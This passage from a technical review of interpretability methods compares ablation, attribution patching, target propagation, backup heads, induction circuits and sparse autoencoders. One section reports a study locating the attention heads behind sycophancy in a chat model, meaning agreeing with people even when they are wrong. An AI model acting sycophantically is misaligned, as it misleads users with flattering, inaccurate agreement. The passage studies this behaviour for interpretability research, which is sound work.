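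Ghorbani and Zou used Shapley values mainly to rank filters by their importance to performance over many images, while Shah and colleagues used COAR scores to predict the output on individual images. Shah and colleagues compared COAR with four other methods, but not with Shapley values, so their tests don't show which of the two would better predict the effects of new ablations.

### Gradients as a shortcut

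A gradient can estimate the effects of changing every component at once. In attribution patching, a researcher runs the network on two inputs and saves each component's activations, $a$ and $a'$. One backward pass then gives the gradient of the output with respect to every activation. The estimated effect of replacing $a$ with $a'$ is

$$(a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial a}.$$

Zhang and colleagues put the cost at two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are.

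The formula estimates the effect of patching one component while leaving the others alone, with the further approximation that the output changes linearly between $a$ and $a'$. Because it considers one component at a time, it misses duplicates, as leave-one-out does. Suppose the output of the two-component network is $5\min(x_A + x_B, 1)$, where each $x$ is 1 for an intact component. When both components are intact, a small change to either one has no effect, so both gradients are zero.

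*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured this weakness on attention heads that take over when others fail. The best gradient method applied to the intact model distinguished these backup heads from other heads with an AUROC of 0.665 (95% confidence interval 0.471 to 0.828). Guessing gives 0.5, so the method may have been no better than chance. Comparing each head's effect before and after removing the primary heads raised the AUROC to 0.941. These results come from one model and one benchmark, but they fit the example, in which B's importance becomes visible only after A is gone.

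### Propagating the answer backwards

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, developed a faster method for transformers. It uses the fact that a token's logit is the dot product of the final residual stream with that token's unembedding vector. A component in the last layer therefore contributes the dot product of its output with this vector to the logit. For components in earlier layers, the method also has to account for what later layers do with their output.

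It does so by working backwards. After an ordinary forward pass, it takes the unembedding vector of the chosen token as its target $t$ and passes it back through each layer:

$$t_{\text{mid}} = t_{\text{later}} + g_{\text{MLP}}(t_{\text{later}}), \qquad t_{\text{earlier}} = t_{\text{mid}} + g_{\text{att}}(t_{\text{mid}}).$$

The functions $g$ are linear approximations to the MLP neurons and attention heads, based on the activations from the forward pass. At each point in the residual stream, $t$ is the direction that raises the chosen logit, both directly and through later layers. A component's score is the dot product of its output with $t$ at the point where that output is added to the stream.

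One forward and one backward pass give the scores for all heads and neurons. Activation patching needs a separate run for each component, and the difference in time is greatest on long texts. On a set of reading-comprehension questions, Jantsch and colleagues computed the scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 129 seconds, while activation patching took 5,371 seconds. On short factual prompts, the times were 5 and 15 seconds.

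To test the estimates' accuracy, they ranked the components and measured how the probability of the right answer changed as they removed the top-ranked ones or kept only those. Their summary score is higher when removing the top-ranked components lowers this probability more and keeping only those components preserves more of it.

| Ranking method | Factual prompts | Sentences like the one about John and Mary |
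|---|---|---|
| Target propagation | 123.5 | 86.9 |
| Attribution patching | 81.4 | 84.4 |
| Size of attention heads' activations | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| Random | 7.8 | 5.7 |

Target propagation scored higher than attribution patching on both tasks, but on the second, a simple ranking of heads by activation scored higher than either. A higher score doesn't always mean a more faithful account of the model. Keeping only some components can raise the probability of the answer above its level in the full network, because components that lower it are missing. This increases the score even though the partial network no longer behaves like the original.

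In a more informative test, Jantsch and colleagues scored all 1,024 attention heads of the same model with both this method and activation patching, using 200 of the John-and-Mary sentences. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.80, and the two lists of the top 20 heads shared 70% of their heads. The correlation between the complete rankings was only 0.39, because about 900 heads had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise.

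However, the activation patching test that the method agrees with changes only one head at a time. Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation may be less accurate when components interact strongly. The method also explains one token's logit, not its probability, so it misses heads that make the token more likely by lowering the logits of competing tokens.

### Choosing between the methods

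The methods differ in cost by several orders of magnitude, and they don't estimate quite the same thing.

| Method | Computation | What a score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | One run per component | Effect of ablating the component in the intact network |
| COAR | 50,000 to 200,000 runs in the main image tests | Average effect with a fixed share of components missing |
| Neuron Shapley | Thousands of samples per filter | Average effect over sub-networks of every size |
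| Attribution patching | Two forward passes and one backward pass | Approximate effect of patching the component alone |
| Target propagation | One forward pass and one backward pass | Approximate contribution to one token's logit |

Only the methods that use a backward pass take little enough compute for a first search through a large language model. A researcher can then ablate the top components to check them. COAR is the best tested method for predicting what happens when many components are ablated together, because its evaluation measures this directly. Neuron Shapley is better suited to dividing a network's overall performance among its filters.

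Random sampling also adds uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues warn that attribution methods can give different scores when rerun with another random seed. COAR's scores for the vision transformer are particularly vulnerable to this because it estimates 82,944 scores from 200,000 runs, only about 2.4 runs per score. Fitting the regression twice on separate sets of ablations would show which scores are stable enough to interpret individually.

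## Comparing single-component findings with joint removal

Shah and colleagues present component attribution as a complement to studying single components. The table supports this view, since the two approaches have different strengths.

| Question | Study of one component | Joint estimate over many components |
|---|---|---|
| What does the component respond to, and what does it write? | Yes, through test inputs, attention patterns and weights | No |
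| How much does the output depend on it? | Only through ablation, with everything else in place | Yes, as an average over networks with other parts missing |
| What happens if a whole set is missing? | Only if the single effects add up | Yes, if the set resembles those used for fitting |
| Why does the output depend on it? | Yes, if the researcher can trace its inputs and find what reads its output | No |
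| Can anything else do the same job? | Only if the researcher already suspects a substitute | Sometimes, but substitutes and partners can get the same scores |

They overlap on the question of how much the output depends on a component, and there they can give very different answers. One way to measure the difference is to divide the effect of ablating a set of components together by the sum of their leave-one-out effects. If $f(S)$ is the output after ablating the set $S$, and $\varnothing$ is the empty set, the ratio is

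$$\rho(S) = \frac{f(\varnothing) - f(S)}{\sum_{i \in S} \bigl(f(\varnothing) - f(\{i\})\bigr)}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that the effects of removing each component alone add up to the effect of removing them all together. The ratio is above 1 when components can replace each other, because removing one does little harm and removing all of them does a lot. If the components depend on each other, it is below 1, because removing one already does most of the damage.

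### Name movers and their backups

In sentences like the earlier one about John and Mary, where the answer is the name that has occurred only once, GPT-2 small gives that name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3% of the time. *Interpretability in the Wild* traces this to 26 attention heads in seven groups. Some heads detect that one name occurs twice, and others steer attention away from the repeated name. Three *name mover heads* near the end of the network then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

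The researchers found the name movers by path patching. Path patching replaces a head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along the routes to the logits that bypass other heads. They then found that the more a name mover attended to a name, the more it raised that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. They also passed the representations of many names through each head's output-value matrix. For the name movers, the same name was among the top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, the "negative name movers", lowered the logit of the name they attended to. McDougall and colleagues later studied one of them as a copy-suppression head.

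This is strong evidence for a role, but *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that ablating all three name movers changed the difference between the logits of the two names by only 0.28, from an original value of 2.57. Eight *backup name mover heads*, which normally contribute little, took over. Ablating the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

Self-repair can make a component's leave-one-out effect smaller than its contribution. If a component adds $D$ to the output and other components compensate for $R$ of that when it is removed, its leave-one-out effect is only $D - R$. Suppose a name mover head raises the right name's lead by 3, and a backup head adds 2.5 only if the name mover is missing. Ablating the name mover alone lowers the lead by 0.5. Ablating the backup alone changes nothing, because it was adding nothing. Ablating both lowers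 the lead by 3, which is six times the sum of the single effects.

Leave-one-out therefore underestimates the contribution of both heads. Removing the name mover has little effect because the backup compensates, and removing the backup has little effect because the name mover is still working. A dormant backup is also harder to find than a duplicate that is always active. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that a backup and an irrelevant head can have the same activation, gradient and leave-one-out effect in the intact model.

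### The hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair between whole layers. When they ablated one attention layer while a language model recalled a fact, another attention layer compensated. Ablating a layer usually affected only a few later layers, which suggests that researchers can search a small part of the network for the source of the repair.

McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in models trained without dropout, so it must have some other cause in those models. Dropout would be an obvious explanation because it switches off random units during training, which rewards a network for performing well without them.

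The damage from an ablation can also shrink without another component taking over the ablated component's function. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers lower the logit of the model's most likely token. If these layers lower it less when other components raise it less, part of the damage from ablating an earlier component will disappear. A copy-suppression head could have the same effect, because it has less to suppress once the name movers are ablated.

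Normalisation is another possible cause. Transformers rescale the residual stream before passing it to later layers, so removing one output can change the weight of all the others. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tests this by freezing the rescaling. The backup heads then stood out more clearly, which is evidence that they are not just a by-product of normalisation.

### Finding backups by removing known heads first

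Conditional co-ablation looks for backups by measuring every head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a known set $S$. If $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the model's predictions, head $u$ gets the score

$$\mathcal{E}\bigl(f(S) - f(S \cup \{u\})\bigr) - \mathcal{E}\bigl(f(\varnothing) - f(\{u\})\bigr).$$

A dormant backup head scores high because its effect starts at zero and grows. A head scores zero if it is irrelevant or if it matters equally in both conditions.

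Measuring effects only after the removal identifies backup heads less accurately than comparing effects with and without the removal, because it also picks out heads that already mattered before it. The best method using only effects after the removal distinguished the eight backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.767, compared with 0.941 for the difference between the two conditions.

The researchers also checked whether any comparable damage would reveal the same backups. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and size of effect. Removing these sets gave an average AUROC of 0.40, no better than guessing. The backups therefore respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. When the researchers removed the name movers but held the backups they had found at their normal outputs, the right name's lead fell sharply. Adding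 these backups to the known circuit reduced a measure of its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, so about half the gap remained.

In this case, each approach supplied something the other needed. The study of roles identified which heads to remove together. A joint estimate based on random ablations would seldom have removed all three name movers at once. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and a random choice of 14 includes all three in about 0.07% of cases, or 37 runs out of 50,000. A random half of the heads would include all three in 12% of cases, but the model might no longer do the task without that many heads. Regression could still attribute some contribution to the backup heads if they respond to the loss of one or two name movers, but it would probably underestimate how much they can contribute.

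### Induction heads and their community

Wang made a similar comparison for copying, between the five known induction heads in GPT-2 small and a group of 30 heads that includes them. The larger group came from a search for communities of heads that are well placed to communicate:

1. Calculate the strength of composition for every pair of heads, separately for keys, queries and values. In GPT-2 small this gives 28,512 possible connections.
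2. Compare each strength $C$ with others of the same type between heads the same number of layers apart, using the score
$$z = \frac{C - \text{median}}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}},$$
where MAD is the median distance from the median.
3. Keep the connections with unusually high scores, with a threshold that limits the expected share of false ones to 5%. This left 1,051.
4. Treat the heads as points in a network, with links weighted by the number of connections between them, and use a standard algorithm to divide it into groups with more internal links than chance would produce.

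The algorithm found five communities of 19 to 38 heads. Ten runs with different random seeds gave similar but not identical divisions, and all five induction heads were in the same community every time. Wang then ablated that community. The algorithm had divided the heads using only the weights, but Wang needed the induction heads' known role to choose which community to test.

The table shows how much of the copying ability each ablation destroyed in six models. A value above 100% means the model predicted the second copy worse than the first.

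| Model | Community, out of all heads | Five top induction heads | Whole community | Random heads from the same layers | Random heads outside the community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
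| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

The clearest evidence is from GPT-2 medium. Removing its top five induction heads raised its average loss on the second copy only from 0.20 to 0.62 nats, while removing the community raised it to 11.70, close to the 12.52 nats for tokens the model was seeing for the first time. The community contains an eighth of the model's heads, but removing random groups of the same size barely increased the loss. A researcher who tested only the top five heads would have concluded that they hardly matter for copying.

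The result for Pythia-2.8B is harder to interpret. Its community includes more than half of the heads in each of 17 layers, so no control group can match it layer by layer without including some of the same heads. The layer-matched controls shared 222 heads with the community, and removing them destroyed 90.5% of the copying ability, nearly as much as removing the community itself.

The other control for Pythia-2.8B avoids this overlap by drawing 443 heads from the 581 outside the community. Each draw uses about three quarters of the available heads, so two draws share about 338 heads on average, and the five draws are close to repeats of one experiment. They show that the model can copy without most of the heads outside the community, but not that copying needs all 443 heads inside it. The damage in the layer-matched control suggests that removing about half of those 443 heads is enough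 to stop copying, and copying could depend on a much smaller group.

Results from two other models also need caution. In GPT-Neo, ablating random groups destroyed most of the copying ability, so Wang treats that model as a caveat and not as evidence. Without GPT-Neo, the range for the five induction heads is 3.6% to 60.8%. In GPT-2 large, ablating the community raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, so the model was badly damaged in general.

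Wang also divided the community in GPT-2 small into parts. Its previous-token head alone accounted for 1.9% of the copying ability, and the other 24 heads that are not induction heads accounted for 13.5%. Ablating these 25 heads together destroyed 72.9%, almost five times the sum, which suggests that they can compensate for each other's removal. But the separate effects of the 25 heads and the five induction heads add up to 133.7%, more than the 94.7% for the whole community. This fits the earlier suggestion that some of the 25 supply the induction heads' input. A group can therefore contain both heads that can replace each other and heads that work together, and a single ratio for the whole group could hide both relationships.

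### Many image-reading heads with small effects

Ablating a single component can have a small effect because other components compensate for the loss, or because many components each contribute a little. Kim and colleagues suggest the first explanation, self-repair, as a reason why ablating single heads in vision-language models revealed less than regression on joint ablations. But if 40 heads each supplied 2.5% of the information, ablating any one of them could have just as small an effect without self-repair.

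The good fit of the regression doesn't distinguish these explanations, because a linear formula also explains two thirds of the variance in the earlier example of two perfect duplicates. Adding up the effects of ablating each head alone would be a better test. A total close to the effect of ablating every head together would suggest that each head contributes part of the effect, while a much smaller total would suggest that the heads can replace each other.

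Kim and colleagues learned more about the roles of heads from their joint estimate than a COAR score usually provides, because their ablations only stopped heads from reading the image. A high score in their estimate therefore means that the answer depends on what the head reads from the image.

Pictures of similar objects tended to have the same high-scoring heads, and which heads scored highly depended more on what the picture showed than on how it looked. How strongly a head attended to the image did not reliably predict its score. These results suggest that some heads handle particular kinds of object. Confirming this would require testing what each head copies from the image, as was done for the name movers.

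### Single effects that add up to too much

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, report the opposite pattern in Gemma-2-9B-it, a chat model. They studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with people even when they are wrong. They instructed the model to play characters who agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict, then ablated heads singly and in groups. They measured the effect by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they differ more.

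The joint effect of ablating six important heads was only 17% to 24% of the sum of their single effects, depending on the character. With ten heads, it was 96% to 148% of the sum. Jain and colleagues conclude that the six heads compensate for each other almost completely. However, when heads back each other up, the joint effect is larger than the sum, as with the name movers. A smaller joint effect is more likely if the heads form a chain or if their ablations change the predictions in opposite directions.

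KL divergence complicates the comparison further. For small changes, it is roughly proportional to the squared length of the change in the logits, after weighting the tokens by their probability. If ablating two heads changes the weighted logits by $a$ and $b$, and the changes simply add, the joint effect divided by the sum of the single effects is

$$\frac{\lVert a + b \rVert^2}{\lVert a \rVert^2 + \lVert b \rVert^2}.$$

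The ratio is 2 if the two changes are identical, 1 if they are at right angles and 0 if they cancel. Two heads that don't interact can therefore produce any ratio from 0 to 2. All the pairs Jain and colleagues report fall in this range, from 0.16 for a pair they call redundant to 1.74 for a pair they call synergistic.

Heads 10 and 11 in layer 22 are one of the redundant pairs, with a ratio of 0.235. Heads in the same layer don't receive each other's output, so neither can directly compensate when the other is removed. A simpler explanation would be that the two heads have opposing effects. Measuring the signed change in one logit difference would show whether this is the case.

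The same study gives two examples of how a head's attention can be a poor guide to its contribution. Head 7 in layer 30 had the largest sycophancy-specific effect under ablation, but did not stand out on any of six measures, such as how widely it spread its attention. Head 12 in layer 26 changed its attention the most when the model played a sycophantic character, but ablating it made little difference.

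### Groups that matter for every task

Ablating a group can also do a lot of damage because the group is important for almost everything the model does. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* on five language models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks included addition, logic, sentences like the one about Mary and John, and school science questions.

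For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored the components with two fast attribution methods, EAP-IG and RelP, and selected the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected in at least half of the examples. They measured how consistent the circuit was by the share of each example's selection that belonged to it. To measure how specific it was, they calculated

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5} \sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B,$$

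where $\Delta_A^B$ is the accuracy lost on task $A$ after ablating the circuit for task $B$. A gap of zero means that ablating the task's own circuit does no more harm than ablating another task's.

| Measure | Attribution method | Heads and whole MLP layers | Single MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (median) | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| | RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap (percentage points) | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 29.4 |
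| | RelP | 5.4 | 26.8 |

The circuits of heads and MLP layers recur across examples but are hardly specific to a task. For most tasks, ablating them still did more damage than ablating random components of the same types, so this usual control would not have revealed the lack of specificity. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them whole MLP layers. One of the three shared heads attended mostly to the token that marks the beginning of the text, a common pattern that provides little information about any task.

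Addition was an exception. Li and Subramani compared pairs of tasks and ablated only the components in one task's circuit that were not in the other's. Ablating the components specific to the addition circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Circuits of heads and layers can therefore contain task-specific components, but researchers have to test for them.

The circuit also depended more on the attribution method than on the task. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components they share, divided by the number that appear in at least one. For heads and MLP layers, the two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Both methods may also miss dormant backups. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, EAP-IG identified the backup name movers in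 GPT-2 small with an AUROC of only 0.581.

Wang's results show the same tension between finding all the heads involved in a task and finding heads specific to it. Ablating the five induction heads in GPT-2 small raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.09 nats, while ablating the community of 30 heads raised it by 0.51. The larger group accounts for more of the copying but also contributes more to other tasks.

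### Choosing a set by removal and recovery

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, developed a search that avoids some of these problems by scoring sets of heads jointly. They gave Pythia-410M prompts containing 200 letters, some B and the rest C, and asked it to choose between two words. Changing the number of Bs from 50 to 150 shifted the model's preference by an amount $\Delta$. For each set of heads they calculated two scores:

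$$\text{removal} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{ablated}}|}{|\Delta|}, \qquad \text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta - \Gamma|}{|\Delta|}.$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{ablated}}$ is the shift that remains after ablation. $\Gamma$ is the shift they could produce by leaving the letters unchanged and giving the heads their average outputs from prompts with the other number of Bs. They measured recovery in both directions and averaged the results. The effect of removing the heads could reflect general damage to the model, whereas a high recovery score requires the heads to produce a change of the right size and direction.

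The search adds one head at a time, choosing the one that, together with the heads already selected, most improves the average of the removal and recovery scores. When all the Bs came first, a single head was enough, with a removal score of 0.906 and a recovery score of 0.974. Random heads from the same layer had an average removal score of 0.020. When the Cs came first, 12 heads reached a removal score of only 0.655.

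Li and colleagues then tested the same selected heads on new inputs. When they ablated eight heads chosen only on yes-or-no questions about letters, the model's accuracy on English reports, such as whether an item was open or closed, fell by 8.2 percentage points. Ablating random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8 points. But the heads did not transfer reliably between orders of the letters. With eight heads, the recovery scores on other orders ranged from −0.84 to 0.89, so even a high score is evidence only about the kind of input tested.

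The method would probably also miss dormant backup heads, because it chooses candidates for the joint search by shortlisting heads that write towards one of the answers in the intact model, then testing them one at a time.

### A procedure for using both approaches

Starting from a component's role makes sense when its behaviour suggests a mechanism that artificial inputs can isolate, as repeated random tokens do for copying. It is also better for predicting what the component will do on unfamiliar inputs. Joint estimates are a better starting point when there is no hypothesis about the mechanism, when single ablations have little effect, or when the aim is to edit the model by removing components. The following steps check one kind of result against the other.

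1. **Choose an output in which effects can add.** The difference between two logits is usually suitable, whereas accuracy and KL divergence are not.
2. **If the starting point is a role, ablate all the components that have it.** Compare the joint effect with the sum of the single effects. If the behaviour survives, keep those components ablated and measure the effect of every other one again. Then hold any newly important components at their normal outputs, to test whether they were making up for the loss.
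3. **If the starting point is a joint estimate, test the highest-scoring components for roles.** Examine what excites them, where they attend and what their weights write. Use any proposed role to predict new inputs on which the component should matter and others on which it shouldn't, then ablate it on both. If no role passes, report only the contribution.
4. **Find out why a joint effect is smaller than the sum.** Ablate the earlier component while holding the later one at its normal output. If most of the damage disappears, the two form a chain. If it doesn't, check whether their separate effects have opposite signs.
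5. **Use controls for size, layer and task.** When comparing the group with random ones from the same layers, report any heads they share. Ablate groups found for unrelated tasks as well, and measure the loss on ordinary text. If a group is so large that no separate control exists, look for a smaller group within it.
6. **Test recovery as well as removal, then fix the set and change the inputs.** Selecting new components for each kind of input would show only that the search can always find something.

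## Choosing the unit of analysis

Both approaches start from a list of components. So far these have been parts of the architecture (filters, heads and MLP neurons), but researchers can divide a network in other ways. How they divide it and how they count the parts can determine whether the same prediction seems to depend on a few parts or on thousands.

### Heads or channels

At each position, an attention head in GPT-2 small computes 64 numbers, called channels. Each channel scales a fixed vector that the head adds to the residual stream, so a channel can count as a component, just as an MLP neuron can. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) treats channels this way in a model with GPT-2 small's architecture, which has 46,080 channels and neurons. Oskin ranked them by how much each directly added to the logit of the predicted token, then counted how many it took to reach 90% of their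 total.

The median over 115 confident predictions was 53 components. When Oskin counted each head as one component, using the same model and predictions, 24 were enough, and attention's apparent share rose from 27% to 45%.

Suppose, for example, that each of a head's 64 channels adds 0.05 to a logit, while each of ten neurons adds 0.5. The head ranks first if its channels are counted together, because they add 3.2 in total, but all of them rank below the ten neurons if each channel is counted separately.

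A head's channels all share the same attention weights, so the whole head is the natural unit for studying where information comes from. The division into channels is also partly arbitrary, because multiplying $W_V$ by a rotation and $W_O$ by the rotation's inverse gives the head a different set of 64 channels without changing its output. An MLP neuron can't be redefined so freely, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately.

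The counting method matters even more than the unit. Suppose two components add 6 and 4 to a logit, a thousand others add 0.1 each, and another thousand subtract 0.1 each. The net total is 10, which the top two components supply by themselves. But the absolute values add up to 210, and reaching 90% of that takes 1,792 components. In Oskin's model, counting by absolute value raised the median count from 53 to 23,971.

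Ablation supports the smaller number. Removing a median of 13 top-ranked components changed the prediction, and a search found groups of about eight that could produce the original prediction with all other channels and neurons at that position zeroed. These groups are not unique, since searches from two starting points found groups with no components in common for about a fifth of predictions. The ranking also counts only direct effects on the logit, so it misses components that act through later ones.

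### Three features in two neurons

Smaller units don't help if the network spreads a feature over several of them. This happens in superposition, where a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in its activation space. Superposition works as long as few features are present at once.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, A and B, and represents cats with the direction (1, 0), text with (0, 1) and cars with (0.6, 0.8). A later layer can estimate how strongly each feature is present by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction.

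| Picture shows | Neuron A | Neuron B | Match with "cat" | Match with "text" | Match with "car" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Text | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| A car | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

The best match is correct in every row, although neither neuron responds only to cars. Neuron A responds to cats and cars, and neuron B to text and cars, so both are polysemantic. A researcher who looked only at the pictures that activate A most would call it a cat neuron.

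A faint cat (0.6) with some text (0.8) produces the same activations as a car, so the two can't be told apart from the layer's activations. If each feature occurs independently in 1% of pictures, cats and text occur together in only one in 10,000, so the network loses little by sharing neurons.

Ablation is harder to interpret in such a layer. Setting A to zero removes all trace of cats, but it also changes a car's activations to (0, 0.8), which match text best. The network's answers about cars then get worse both because information is lost and because later layers receive misleading input.

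### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

A sparse autoencoder, the tool that found the missing curve detectors, tries to recover such directions from the activations alone. Its encoder computes how strongly each feature is present in an activation vector $x$,

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}),$$

and the sum of the features' directions, weighted by these strengths, gives the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, apart from a constant. In the standard version, training minimises

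$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i,$$

where the first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises using many features.

In the two-neuron example, the autoencoder could reconstruct a car as 0.6 of "cat" plus 0.8 of "text", at a penalty of $1.4\lambda$. If it learns a separate direction for cars, the penalty falls to $\lambda$. Since cars alone are much more common than faint cats with text, learning this third direction lowers the average loss. The autoencoder would then also represent a faint cat with text as a car.

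In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues argue that features found this way are better units for tracing a model's computation than heads and neurons, because heads and neurons are polysemantic and hard to interpret.

### Errors and unstable features

The reconstruction is imperfect, so replacing a model's activations with it makes the model worse. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test that replaced one layer of GPT-4 with a 16-million-feature autoencoder. The altered model predicted text only as well as GPT-4 had after using 10% of its training compute.

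An autoencoder can also reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four kinds of autoencoder the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, all four explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and these were mostly the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input, recovered 43%.

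The true features of a real language model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions partly fixed at random values. The restricted versions scored about as well on the usual tests, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. One of these baselines is less random than it sounds, because it lets each direction move as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stays at 0.8 or above. The learned part can therefore be up to 0.6 of the direction's length. The result is still a good reason not to treat those scores as proof that an autoencoder has found a model's features.

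The features can also change when only the random seed changes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30% of the features in a 131,000-feature autoencoder trained on Llama 3 8B were shared across seeds. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature from one had a close match in another about 75% of the time. These autoencoders were smaller, with 16,384 features each, and were trained on a different model, so the two figures don't conflict.

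Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that reappeared across runs contributed most to the reconstruction. Removing them hurt it much more than removing four times as many unstable features, a number chosen to make up for how seldom the unstable ones fire. Together, the unstable features covered similar regions of activation space in every run, so they were not just noise. The autoencoders seem to divide the same region in different ways, as they do with the continuous range of curve orientations.

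The list of features also depends on the size of the sparse autoencoder. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) showed in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that features from a large autoencoder often break down into combinations of features from a smaller one. They recommend choosing a size to suit the task unless a better method of finding units is developed.

### The case for keeping neurons

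Neurons and heads are parts of the model itself, so analyzing them introduces no reconstruction error and doesn't depend on how a researcher trained a second model to explain the first. Oskin adds that anyone who uses such an explainer has to understand the explainer first.

The usual objection is that a behaviour involves too many neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with four kinds of sentence in which a verb has to agree with its subject, such as "The parents" followed by "are" or "is". For each kind, they used 300 pairs of sentences to rank the components and 40 other pairs to test them. They kept only the top-ranked components, fixed the rest at their averages and measured

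$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the average difference between the logits of the right and wrong verb forms. $M$ is the intact model, $C$ keeps only the chosen components and $\varnothing$ keeps none. The ideal score is 1. They also ablated the chosen components and kept the others, for which the ideal score is 0.

Two changes made the neuron circuits about as small as those built from autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, each of which mixes the effects of all the layer's neurons. Using the neurons' own activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues then replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which holds the attention weights and other nonlinear steps fixed while computing a gradient. RelP needs one backward pass instead of the ten they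 used for integrated gradients. With about 200 neurons, both scores were nearly perfect.

They also traced how the instruction-tuned version of the model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The method returned 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state. In most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

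The researchers chose the 23 neurons based on their descriptions, which is partly why the neurons are easy to explain together, and they acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily. Neurons in a small circuit may also have more than one role. The entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B are better evidence of single roles, while the neuron circuits that Li and Subramani found varied widely between examples.

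### Sets of heads for a concept

Some researchers keep the model's own parts but group them. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, look for the heads that write in the direction of a concept. They represent the concept as a vector $v$, taken for instance from a sparse autoencoder or from the model's average activations on relevant texts. If $a_h(p)$ is the output of head $h$ on prompt $p$, the head's score is

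$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{p \in D} \cos\bigl(a_h(p), v\bigr),$$

averaged over a set $D$ of prompts about the concept. The highest-scoring heads, between three and ten in their experiments, form the concept's module. Multiplying their outputs by a single number strengthens or weakens it.

In Gemma-2-2B-it, which has 208 attention heads, the module for "French" had five heads, all in later layers. Reversing the sign of their outputs reduced the share of French questions answered in French from 85.35% to 1.66%. Adjusting the autoencoder feature directly reduced it to 3.98% at best.

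Other modules are less specific. When the "San Francisco" module's output was reversed, the model listed New York City and London among five cities in California. As with the entity cells, reversing an output is a stronger intervention than ablating it.

Cosine similarity ignores the size of a head's output. A head that adds a vector of length 0.1 exactly along $v$ scores 1, while a head that adds a vector of length 10 with a cosine of 0.5 scores only 0.5, although it moves the residual stream 50 times as far in that direction. The score also misses heads that affect the concept only through other components. So although Su and colleagues' sets are useful for controlling a model, they are not complete lists of the heads that a concept depends on.

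### Dividing the weights

Parameter decomposition divides the weights instead of the activations. Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top,$$

where each piece reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes another, $u_c$. Dividing a matrix neuron by neuron is a special case of this, but the pieces can also cut across neurons and heads, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns.

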